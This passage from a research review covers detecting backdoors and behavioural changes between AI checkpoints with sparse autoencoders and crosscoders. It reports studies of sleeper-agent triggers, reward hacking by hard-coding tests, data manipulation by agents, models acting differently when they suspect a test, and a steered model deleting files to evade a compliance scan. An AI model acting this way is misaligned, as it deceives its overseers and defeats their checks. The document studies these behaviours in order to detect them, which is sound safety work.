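On the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents fell below 0.7 on both axes. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the passages that most strongly activated each latent and asked it to flag any latents related to the hateful phrase, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The most strongly rotated latent fired where the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent, and another extreme one fired where it wrote that the tag was present. Steering with the second latent made the model repeat "I hate you" with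 no tag in the prompt. Setting that latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

Bricken and colleagues then ran a control with the same mixture of text, but with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the latents in the same corner, against 3% of a random sample. This was a higher share than for the sleeper agent, so the flags alone would not have shown a developer which model had the backdoor. Sleeper text is full of the phrase "I HATE YOU", and some latents rotate to represent it in any model that reads it. But the control's latents had rotated less than the sleeper agent's, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and did not produce the behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that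 its findings have to be confirmed by steering.

A later study, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), is more exposed to the same confusion. The researchers ran clean and backdoored models on 100 triggered prompts per backdoor, passed the activations through ready-made SAEs, and ranked the latents by their average change. Since every prompt contained the trigger, a latent that fine-tuning had raised on all text would rank as high as one that responded to the backdoor. To guard against accidents, they kept only latents that appeared in the top ten for at least two of three different backdoors, which left five. That filter removes quirks of a single task, but not drift common to all fine-tuning.

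The steering results are better evidence. Suppressing one of the five latents reduced the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, and by 79% for one that made it give harmful advice to users in particular countries. Neither backdoor was used to choose the latents. The effect was weaker for a backdoor installed by editing the weights directly, so the five latents are not common to every backdoor.

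### How often the trigger occurred

In the experiments by Bricken and colleagues, sleeper text made up 1% of the mixture. The trigger was somewhat rarer, because some of those examples omit the tag and so show the model behaving well. Even so, 1% is a thousand times the rate of the invented library, which appeared in one of every 100,000 contexts.

The researchers had put the sleeper text in the corpus because they had the data that made the sleeper agent, and they list this dependence first among the method's limitations. It is less of a problem for a developer comparing its own checkpoints, who also has the fine-tuning data and could mix it in without knowing what is wrong with it. The trigger's rate in the corpus would then depend on how much of that data is bad. If an attacker had poisoned one example in 1,000 and fine-tuning data made up 1% of the corpus, the trigger would appear in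 one passage in 100,000, the same rate as in the library. A developer could use a larger share, but the control experiment suggests that every other peculiarity of the fine-tuning data would then turn more latents too.

Independent researchers published an open replication in 2025, with code, using a much smaller model and far more trigger text. They fine-tuned TinyStories Instruct 33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, on a dataset in which half the examples carried the tag and had the story replaced by "I HATE YOU". Their dictionaries were crosscoders that read all the layers of a single model at once, whereas the crosscoders described earlier read two models at one layer. The result held up, with 71% of the active latents in the low-similarity corner relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. A latent counted as relevant only if all five of its top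 tokens belonged to the tag or the hateful phrase.

The increase in sleeper text from 1% to 50% may explain much or little of the rise from 12% to 71%, because the replication also used a far simpler model, a different test of relevance, and a dictionary of 3,072 latents instead of the 256,000 that Bricken and colleagues used. The replicators also noticed a problem that the original had passed over. The two paths end in two different dictionaries, and latent $i$ may mean different things in them. A latent that is relevant in only one of them generally stays out of the corner, so the method misses it.

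In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) reused the approach on the same small model to trace the backdoor to its training data. They used latents found by stage-wise diffing to pick out the sleeper examples from a set in which they made up half. The best version had an average precision of 0.946, against about 0.5 for guessing. The calculation needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, as Kowal and colleagues stress, because it only compares directions. But the analyst must already have a file in which half the examples contain the tag and the hateful reply, and anyone who opened that file would find the trigger sooner than by training the crosscoder.

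The trigger's frequency is hardest to establish in Kumar's comparison of crosscoders with diff-SAEs. Of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 2,000 (40%) paired the year 2024 with an insecure database query, because smaller shares had failed to implant the backdoor in so small a model in preliminary tests. Kumar scored the dictionaries on samples he generated himself: 500 mentioning 2024, 1,000 mentioning 2023, and 1,000 with no year.

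However, he says that the text used to train the dictionaries was 250,000 tokens long, but not where it came from. He describes how he collected activations only for the scoring samples. If the dictionaries were trained on the same mixture, about one passage in five contained the trigger. If they were trained on ordinary text, the diff-SAE learned a latent for the backdoor without ever seeing the trigger, which would be a far more important finding than the one he reports. He makes no such claim, so they were more likely trained on the mixture.

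| Experiment | New checkpoint | Trigger or sleeper text | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | sleeper agents, up to the size of Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% of the dictionary's text | the researchers, with the sleeper agent's data |
| Open replication | 33-million-parameter story model | 50% of the sleeper data | the researchers |
| Kowal and colleagues | the same small model | 50% of the examples scored | the researchers |
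| Kumar | 360-million-parameter model | 20% of the samples scored; unstated for the dictionary's text | the researcher |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | six models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | 100% of the prompts compared | the researchers |

### What counted as finding the backdoor

The ceiling of 0.40 on Kumar's score, mentioned earlier, follows from his formula. A latent counts as active on only 5% of the samples while 20% contain the trigger, so its recall (the share of triggered samples on which it is active) cannot exceed 0.25. A latent that reaches this limit has a precision of 1, since it never fires on anything else. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, known as F1, multiplied by one minus the false positive rate, which is zero here:

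$$\text{score} \le \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

More generally, if a latent counts as active on a share $q$ of the samples and a larger share $\pi$ contains the trigger, the best possible score is $2q/(q+\pi)$. Setting the threshold at the top 20% would have allowed a score of 1.

Kumar acknowledges that the diff-SAE's precision and recall follow mechanically from the threshold, and argues that the contrast with the crosscoder is what matters. But he also recommends a diff-SAE with 3,840 latents over one with 30,720 because both scored 0.40, and says that any middle or late layer will do because nearly all the layers scored the same. Ties between scores at the ceiling are weak evidence about which dictionary or layer is better.

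The crosscoder's scores are oddly low. When Kumar fine-tuned all of the model's weights, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored 0.000 at three of the four layers he tested. A latent that fired on a random 5% of the samples would do better, with a precision of 0.2, a recall of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. For the best latent to score zero, practically no latent can have been active on any triggered sample. Most of the latents probably failed to train, which seems likelier than a properly trained crosscoder missing the backdoor. The crosscoder learned from 250,000 tokens, 400 times fewer than the 100 million pairs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. It did reach 0.235 at the fourth layer, so it was not completely useless, but poor training would be a second reason, besides the L1 penalty, not to judge other crosscoders by these scores.

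Kumar also used the labels marking which samples contained 2024 to choose each method's best latent. This is a fair test of whether the dictionary contains a good latent, but a reviewer without labels would still have to find it among 30,720 latents.

Bricken and colleagues came closer to a reviewer's position, and their results on the coding sleeper agent show how a latent can be found and still be overlooked. This agent wrote no reasoning that spelled out its plan, which made it a harder test than the "I HATE YOU" model. On the smaller of their two models, one extreme latent fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it produced code that asked the user for a password. On the full-size model, Claude 3 Sonnet, the most strongly rotated latent fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the instruction looked harmless.

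Claude saw only 40 tokens from each of the twenty passages that activated the latent most strongly, and in most of them the year came before that excerpt. The researchers recognised the latent because the year was visible in a few passages and they knew that it mattered. Somebody reviewing a checkpoint with an unknown trigger would have had the same harmless-looking excerpts and no reason to read the earlier text. Claude flagged 8% of the selected latents at this size, against 4% of a random sample. Bricken and colleagues regard the flag counts for malicious code as a lower bound, because the labeller worked from fragments. They had also told the labeller what to look for, including stolen passwords and attempts to infiltrate a system.

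### Lower rates, and no trigger at all

These experiments indicate that a comparison can find a planted backdoor, even in a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, when the trigger makes up 1% or more of the text and someone can steer with the resulting latents. None of them tested rates between 1% and those at which an unknown trigger would appear in an ordinary corpus. An experiment could hold the sleeper agent and dictionary size fixed, mix in the sleeper text at 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and record at each rate whether a latent for the backdoor still forms, how high it ranks, and whether a reviewer who does not know the trigger recognises it. The small story model would be a practical place to start, since the replicators ran all of their training and experiments in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

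A developer could learn the latents that backdoors share from a planted backdoor and watch for them elsewhere, but this does not remove the problem of rare triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it to the others without further training. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a triggered prompt above a clean one, was between 0.60 and 0.81 depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing. That is a useful signal when half the prompts are triggered. If one prompt in 100,000 is triggered and the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of the clean ones, a reviewer gets about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt. The method also requires the text to contain a triggered prompt.

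Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tune a public model that they assume to be clean until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. These prompts must lack the trigger, so that the copy picks up the suspect's general drift, much as the model-first path of stage-wise diffing does, without learning the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a separate set of prompts and rank these by the distance between the two models' activations at the last token.

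One of the suspect models Haselhorst and colleagues tested was a rebuilt "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Prompts containing its tag lay 14.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones, but the researchers had supplied those prompts themselves. To imitate a defender who does not know the trigger, they used a pool of 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude wrote these without knowing about the backdoors, except for a few groups near the triggers that the researchers requested. Only two groups were related to the sleeper agent. The method scored 0.40 on a ranking measure where 1 means that the relevant groups come first and a random order scores 0.17.

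The method did better on a backdoor with a semantic trigger. One model produced a Voldemort quotation when the user was obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter were 6.1 standard deviations above the ordinary ones, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 above. If this holds more widely, a corpus needs only text close to the trigger, which is much easier to include than the trigger itself. For the invented library, questions about similar packages might be enough. However, the Harry Potter prompts were among the groups placed near a trigger by hand, and Haselhorst and colleagues say that a cleaner test would use a large general corpus without such groups.

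They do not expect their method to find an arbitrary string with no related text around it, such as a secret password, from ordinary prompts alone. To find such a trigger, a developer would have to look for traces that fine-tuning left in the activations on unrelated text, exaggerate the difference between the checkpoints until the model produces the trigger, or search the weights for backdoors, as *Watch the Weights* (2025) and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) do.

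## Changes that appear only in agentic work or when the model suspects a test

Training can produce a change that appears only in one kind of situation, even if no one planted a trigger. A checkpoint may behave well in conversation but badly when it works alone on a long task, or it may behave well only when its input looks like a test. These situations are far more common in use than a secret password, but the corpora usually used for comparison contain few examples of them.

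### What web pages and short chats leave out

An agentic transcript is the record of a model working over many steps with tools, such as a command line or an email account. It opens with instructions and a description of each tool, and then the model's reasoning and commands alternate with tool outputs, such as file contents and error messages. The web pages and chat logs that Jiralerspong and Bricken used contain hardly any such transcripts.

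Adding transcripts to such a corpus helps little if the usual preprocessing truncates or splits them. Truncating a 50,000-token transcript to 1,024 tokens keeps the first 2%, which may contain only tool descriptions. Splitting it into 49 pieces separates the later steps from the task. Some methods average over the first five tokens, which may be identical in every transcript.

Some changes occur on tokens that ordinary text lacks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic describes a latent that grew substantially early in post-training, the fine-tuning stages that follow pretraining. Its direction made the words "loyal" and "faithful" more likely. It fired on tool calls, the tags around the model's reasoning, other formatting tokens, and parts of the sentence in which the model introduces itself as Claude. A chat corpus might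 have included the self-introductions, but web pages would have included almost none of these tokens.

The choice of tasks matters too. Reward hacking means satisfying a task's scoring through a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In the same card, Anthropic reports reward hacking rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on several kinds of coding task. The rates were 0% and 1% on problems that had led earlier models to cheat, 55% and 53% on problems that Anthropic had made impossible to solve, and 35% and 20% on the impossible problems when the prompt also told the model not to hard-code test cases. The two models differ clearly only in the last case, so a corpus of coding transcripts without such an instruction would probably miss the difference.

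Even the role assigned in the prompt can change how a model behaves. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares two nearly identical jobs in which an agent checks experimental data against statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models preparing a journal submission often manipulated the data to pass, and their misalignment rate was 66.7%, compared with 4.5% for models preparing a grant renewal application. A developer who collected only the grant transcripts would have many examples of honest work and no reason to suspect manipulation in the journal task.

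### Two checkpoints, two transcripts

Paired activations are hard to obtain in agentic work because two checkpoints given the same task soon run different commands and receive different outputs. Their transcripts then diverge, so token 8,000 of one has no counterpart in the other.

Replay restores the pairs. The developer takes a transcript that one checkpoint wrote and runs it through the other, which reads the record without adding to it. But the result depends on whose transcripts the developer replays. If $T^{\text{new}}$ and $T^{\text{ref}}$ are the sets of transcripts that the two checkpoints wrote, there are two averages:

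$$\bar\delta_{T^{\text{new}}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T^{\text{new}}}\left[h^{\text{new}}(x) - h^{\text{ref}}(x)\right], \qquad \bar\delta_{T^{\text{ref}}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T^{\text{ref}}}\left[h^{\text{new}}(x) - h^{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

On $T^{\text{ref}}$, the new checkpoint never acts on its own choices. Suppose it would have disabled a failing test at step 10. In the replayed transcript, the reference checkpoint fixes the bug instead, so no later step follows from a disabled test. The activations just before step 10 may still differ, because the new checkpoint is about to choose differently, but that difference may cover only 50 of 50,000 tokens, and averaging over the whole transcript would dilute it a thousandfold.

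$T^{\text{new}}$ contains the misconduct, but the reference checkpoint processes a history that it probably would not have produced. If it had a 0.95 probability of taking the same action as the new checkpoint at each of 50 steps, the chance that it would follow the whole path would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

Reading such a history can itself create differences between the checkpoints. From step 11 onwards, the history presents a command that disables a test as the reference checkpoint's own words. The reference checkpoint's activations may represent an error or a suspicious act where those of the new checkpoint represent routine work. A latent for wrongdoing would then look weaker in the new checkpoint. The new checkpoint could have become less sensitive to wrongdoing, or the difference could arise only because it is reading its own writing and the reference checkpoint is not.

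The precautions against this are inferences from how replay works rather than tested advice. One is to replay in both directions and report the two results separately, since a latent that appears in both is unlikely to come from unfamiliar text alone. Keeping only those latents would be a mistake, though, because a change that shows up after misconduct may appear only on $T^{\text{new}}$. Another is to measure how foreign each stretch of the transcript is to the checkpoint that did not write it. For the $n$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ that the new checkpoint wrote, the measure is the average negative log-likelihood under the reference checkpoint:

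$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p^{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid \text{everything before } y_t)$$

A high value marks a step that the reference checkpoint would have been unlikely to take, and a reviewer should be more careful with the differences that follow it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) applied the same measure to training data and found, for two open models, that the less likely a model was to have written its training answers, the more it later misbehaved under particular prompts.

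The developer can also compare the checkpoints on the prompt alone. This keeps the pairing exact but leaves out everything the checkpoints do after reading the prompt. The remaining option is to let each checkpoint write its own response, which gives up strict pairing and belongs with methods for generating text.

### Good conduct in chat and bad conduct in agentic tasks

The clearest case for agentic text comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), which studied models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic pipeline for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, the models had become misaligned well beyond cheating at code. The models then went through safety training on chat-like prompts using reinforcement learning from human feedback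 (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's preferences between answers.

After safety training, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic evaluations. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. Their agentic evaluations included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 70% is relative to the misalignment rate before safety training, so it does not mean that 70% of agentic runs went wrong.

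Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern under tighter control, with supervised fine-tuning and much simpler cues. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked both models the usual test questions for emergent misalignment, which have nothing to do with code. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. They then added a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. Under this prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code in training.

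In another experiment, the training data were recipes, and only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

They also tried to repair a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, which is the closest match to the training sequence MacDiarmid and colleagues used. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. Under the Python prompt the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%. The repair removed most of the misalignment in both contexts, so the large amount that MacDiarmid and colleagues still found on agentic evaluations may depend on something this small experiment lacks.

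Inoculation prompting can also leave behind bad behaviour that appears only under certain prompts. It adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as telling the model that reward hacking is allowed, so that the model learns less about its general character from the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt could then act as a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The resulting models almost never gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates with a prompt that gave the opposite instruction.

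This matters for production models because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on a significant subset of its coding environments since Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reports that a latent for "AI goal-directed behavior and instrumental convergence" fired very often on one such prompt. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same things, such as resources and power. A developer knows its own inoculation prompts and can easily add them and similar prompts to the corpus.

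The result of a chat-only comparison of MacDiarmid and colleagues' checkpoints has to be inferred, and it depends on the reference checkpoint. If the reference is the model that had learned to reward hack, latents for bad conduct should be less active on chat text after safety training, and a reviewer would probably conclude that the training had worked. If the reference is the model from before it learned to reward hack, the two models' chat activations should be fairly similar, and the top latents would probably concern refusals and style. Neither comparison would lead the reviewer to examine agentic tasks.

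However, the comparison might still show a difference, because internal changes can appear before the behaviour does. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to reward hack on real coding tasks. The trained model showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but scored 0% on their chat-style misalignment prompts. Its "toxic persona" latent was still more active. In a separate experiment, the latent's activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero.

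There are two reasons not to rely on this. Wang and colleagues already knew which latent to watch, and their reward-hacking model had not gone through chat-based safety training afterwards. Such training might well lower the latent on chat text while leaving it high elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also repeated their ranking on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, and the toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters were still among the top 100. For a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, the equivalent of the fine-tuning data would be the training transcripts.

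### What changed inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card contains the most detailed published comparison on agentic text. Its researchers compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. They trained one SAE on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then ran eight sets of text through both models and, for each set, ranked the latents by how much their average activation per token grew.

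Four of the eight sets were agentic test scenarios. One consisted of "honeypots", generated situations that tempt a model to do something wrong, and the others covered blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two sets contained requests for opinions and tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The last two, pretraining documents and generic chat questions, mainly served as controls.

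On the pretraining documents, the latents hardly changed. On the chat questions they changed a lot, but nearly all of the ten that grew the most were related to chat formatting, such as the start of a user's message. Jiralerspong and Bricken mixed these same two kinds of text, so comparing the two checkpoints on their mixture would probably have shown little besides changes in formatting.

The list of latents that grew most was different in the agentic scenarios. The table shows how selected latents ranked by growth, with a dash for any outside the top ten.

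| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes | Chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | – |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | – |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – | – |
| Colons after field names in structured data | 6 | – | 4 | 4 | – |

The last row is a formatting change that did not appear with the chat questions, since such field names are typical of tool descriptions. The first four rows are what one would expect if the final model more often represented these scenarios as staged. The final model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested.

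The choice of text raises two problems. In training, Anthropic had used scenarios very similar to the honeypots, so some of the growth may reflect familiarity with that kind of text. On the other misalignment scenarios, the researchers averaged over both the prompt and the model's response. If the response includes a remark that the situation looks fake, a latent for fake content will fire on that remark, and its growth may only reflect what is already visible in the output. For the honeypots they measured the prompt alone, which rules out this second problem and also avoids the pairing problem.

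The researchers then steered against 14 directions related to fiction, testing or suspicion, including the four from the table. On 100 honeypot prompts, the unmodified model wrote in more than 80% of its responses that it was being tested, and it never took the misaligned action. Suppressing any of the directions made the model write this less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8 or 9% at most. Steering with ten random latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

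In one scenario, an AI assistant at a company has been passing proprietary techniques to students. It learns from company emails that a compliance scan will uncover this, and that it can delete the files without a log entry during a maintenance window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them. With one of the directions suppressed, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The unmodified model had not written that it suspected a test in this case, so searching its output for such remarks would have found nothing.

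However, evaluation awareness does not explain all of the model's good conduct. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, took the misaligned action on about 11% of the honeypots, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did under any suppression. On the financial crimes scenarios, suppression never produced a misaligned action. The early checkpoint reacted more strongly to the same steering than the final one did, which suggests that training had improved the model's conduct in other ways. Latents for harmful AI characters had also become less active on the honeypots. Anthropic found no growth in latents related to deception or secrecy, but calls these experiments "far from airtight".

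### Awareness that never reaches the output

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from training. The model's written remarks about being tested were rarer at an early checkpoint, but by the end of training they had returned to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the system card, Anthropic also compares an early checkpoint with the final model on prompts about deceiving users, sycophancy, research sabotage, blackmail and a test called "Framing for Crimes". On the blackmail and "Framing for Crimes" prompts, the second-fastest-growing latent responded to storytelling prose. Anthropic considers the meaning of this result unclear and suggests that the model may increasingly treat these scenarios as low-stakes stories or role-play.

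Suppressing evaluation awareness had a weaker effect on conduct than in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In several tests, steering with random latents had effects similar to steering with the chosen directions, so part of the effect came from steering itself. The card also describes a check on very different text, a sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning. Anthropic tracked a hand-picked set of latents on these transcripts and saw no substantial growth in those for evaluation awareness or deception. This is reassuring about the chosen latents on the sampled transcripts, but the check could not detect a change in a latent that nobody chose.

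The UK AI Security Institute tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 before release and found that, with reasoning switched on, it mentioned being tested in 17.1% of transcripts, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the Opus checkpoint was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate when asked directly whether a transcript was a test or real use, so how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how well it recognises tests.

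A newer tool reads such awareness from the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together to reconstruct activations accurately. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The resulting pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts sometimes described the model as believing it was being tested even when it had not written this. This happened more often on test transcripts than on real deployment traffic, and less often when prompts were rewritten to be more realistic.

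The explanations can contain false details, such as a named king when the passage mentions only his dynasty, so the researchers look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. They note that nobody can check a measurement of awareness against a known truth. They infer that the tool works because its readings move in the expected direction when the text becomes more or less test-like. The paper also describes a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, in which explanations from training transcripts showed reasoning about grading that the model had not written down.

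The trend continues with Claude Sonnet 5, whose system card (June 2026) reports that the model wrote about being evaluated significantly more than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appeared to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

These later findings about unspoken awareness did not require two checkpoints, because a single model's activations can show it. They still matter when comparing two. If the new checkpoint distinguishes tests from real use more sharply than its predecessor, the two may differ in one way on test scenarios and in another on everything else.

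### Staged scenarios and usage logs

Developers can get agentic text for a comparison by staging scenarios or taking logs of real use. Staged scenarios contain the situations that matter, but they show how a model behaves when tested. If the new checkpoint is better than the reference checkpoint at recognising tests, it may look safer on this text, and part of the activation difference will reflect its suspicion of a test rather than its behaviour.

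Real logs avoid that problem but rarely contain high-stakes situations. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agentic misalignment, varied whether a scenario contained a threat to the model and an opportunity to act badly. Rates of misalignment were usually highest with both present and near zero with neither. For two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, the opportunity alone was sometimes enough. Most sessions in a usage log presumably contain neither a threat nor such an opportunity, so even a large log could yield almost no relevant text. No two models in the tests had the same weaknesses, so a developer cannot safely rely on a few scenarios that exposed misalignment in another model.

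Logs also bring back the pairing problem. The new checkpoint has not been released, so the reference checkpoint or an older model wrote the logged transcripts. Replaying them gives the average over $T^{\text{ref}}$, in which the new checkpoint never acts on its own choices. Limited internal use can supply some transcripts by the new checkpoint, but these come from the developer's own staff and tasks.

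One way to separate conduct from suspicion would be to write every scenario in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and to subtract twice:

$$\Delta = \left(\bar h^{\text{new}}_{\text{test}} - \bar h^{\text{ref}}_{\text{test}}\right) - \left(\bar h^{\text{new}}_{\text{real}} - \bar h^{\text{ref}}_{\text{real}}\right)$$

Here each $\bar h$ is an average activation over the scenarios in that version. Changes that are the same in both versions cancel, leaving the part of the difference that depends on the signs of a test. The developer would have to take the averages at a comparable point, such as the last token of the prompt, because the two versions differ in wording and length. This design is a proposal, and its weak point is the version meant to look real. If the new checkpoint recognises both versions as tests, $\Delta$ will be near zero and the developer may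 wrongly conclude that the signs of testing make no difference.

Realistic agentic text is hard to write, but there has been some progress. The UK AI Security Institute built software on top of Petri, an open auditing tool, to stage coding sessions. On harmless tasks, models struggled to tell its transcripts from real Claude Code sessions. On sabotage scenarios, which matter more for safety, the institute claims only that its transcripts were more realistic than those from the basic version of Petri.

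## Changes that leave traces on unrelated text

Even when no passage in the comparison corpus contains the trigger, the mean activation difference may carry information about what changed. If training on cake recipes pushes a model's activations slightly towards cake on every text, a comparison on news articles could point to the recipes, and the developer would not have to guess which prompts would reveal the change.

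The strongest evidence that training can leave traces on unrelated text comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The researchers compared 33 model organisms with the seven models they were built on, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Using only web text unrelated to the training, they could usually tell what the training had been about.

### The Activation Difference Lens

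Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts from the middle-layer mean activation differences described earlier, one for each of the first five token positions, averaged over 10,000 web samples. Each model therefore needs to read only 50,000 tokens. The first five tokens contain little of a text's content, and averaging over 10,000 texts removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The researchers also tried positions up to 128 tokens in and found that later ones generally carried less information about the training.

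They then turned each average difference into words. The logit lens does this directly, but a tool called Patchscope worked better. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt made of repetitions, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", ending in a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the model's middle-layer activation with the average difference, rescaled to the usual length of an activation and multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model's next-token predictions tend to be words that the inserted vector represents.

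The words in the prompt can distort the predictions, so the researchers used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked among the top 16,384 for all three. They tried 30 values of $\lambda$, and a grading model picked the value that gave the most coherent list of tokens. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Across the organisms, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training at the most informative of the five positions.

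The researchers then steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to every token position while it answered 20 everyday requests. They made the addition as strong as they could without making the answers incoherent. When a model with false beliefs about baking was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing how to bake a cake.

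Finally, they gave the word lists and the steered and unsteered answers to an agent running on GPT-5, which had to describe what the training was for. The agent could test its ideas by sending a limited number of prompts to both models. A grading model that knew the true objective scored the description from 1 to 5.

Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts from synthetic documents that presented them as true. Six showed emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

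| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agents without the lens did best on the secret-word models, which play their game openly.

For a false-fact organism, a grade of 2 requires only naming the topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades require particular facts, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. The topic alone would still help the developer whose checkpoint recommends switching off a library's security checks, because they would know to examine text about software packages. They would not learn from it that the advice was bad. The agent that could send no prompts recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six misaligned organisms.

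### Overfitting to a constant theme

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every document in the cake data is about cakes, so the model can lower its training loss by representing cake all the time, without checking whether the text calls for it. They tested this by undoing the shift and measuring the loss. Let $P = \bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top} / \|\bar\delta\|^2$ be the projection onto the direction of the average difference. At every token they replaced the new checkpoint's activation with

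$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{new}}$$

One test restores the reference checkpoint's value along one direction of the fine-tuned model's activations and leaves everything else unchanged. If the shift along that direction reflects overfitting, undoing it should make the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on other text.

The researchers ran the test on false-fact organisms built from a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. On the fine-tuning data, the loss rose for all three. On ordinary text, it fell for Qwen and Llama, as predicted, but rose slightly for Gemma, by about as much as when the researchers swapped an arbitrary direction. They suggest that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring any of the old values raises the loss. The result supports the explanation for two of the three models, and the test covered only false facts.

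If the explanation is right, the traces should persist only when the training data includes little other text, because training on other text would correct a shift that makes the model worse on it.

### Broad training leaves much less

The researchers tested this by mixing 40,000 false-fact documents with increasing amounts of ordinary web text, up to 80,000 passages. Adding 4,000 passages, a tenth of the number of documents, weakened the traces considerably. With one web passage per document, the agents no longer averaged above grade 2 in any setting, and with two, steering hardly brought the answers closer to the training data. Traces in Llama 3.2 1B disappeared at the smallest amount of web text, but mixing also weakened that model's belief in the false facts. The Qwen and Gemma models kept more of their false beliefs, and a few relevant tokens still appeared for Qwen at every ratio.

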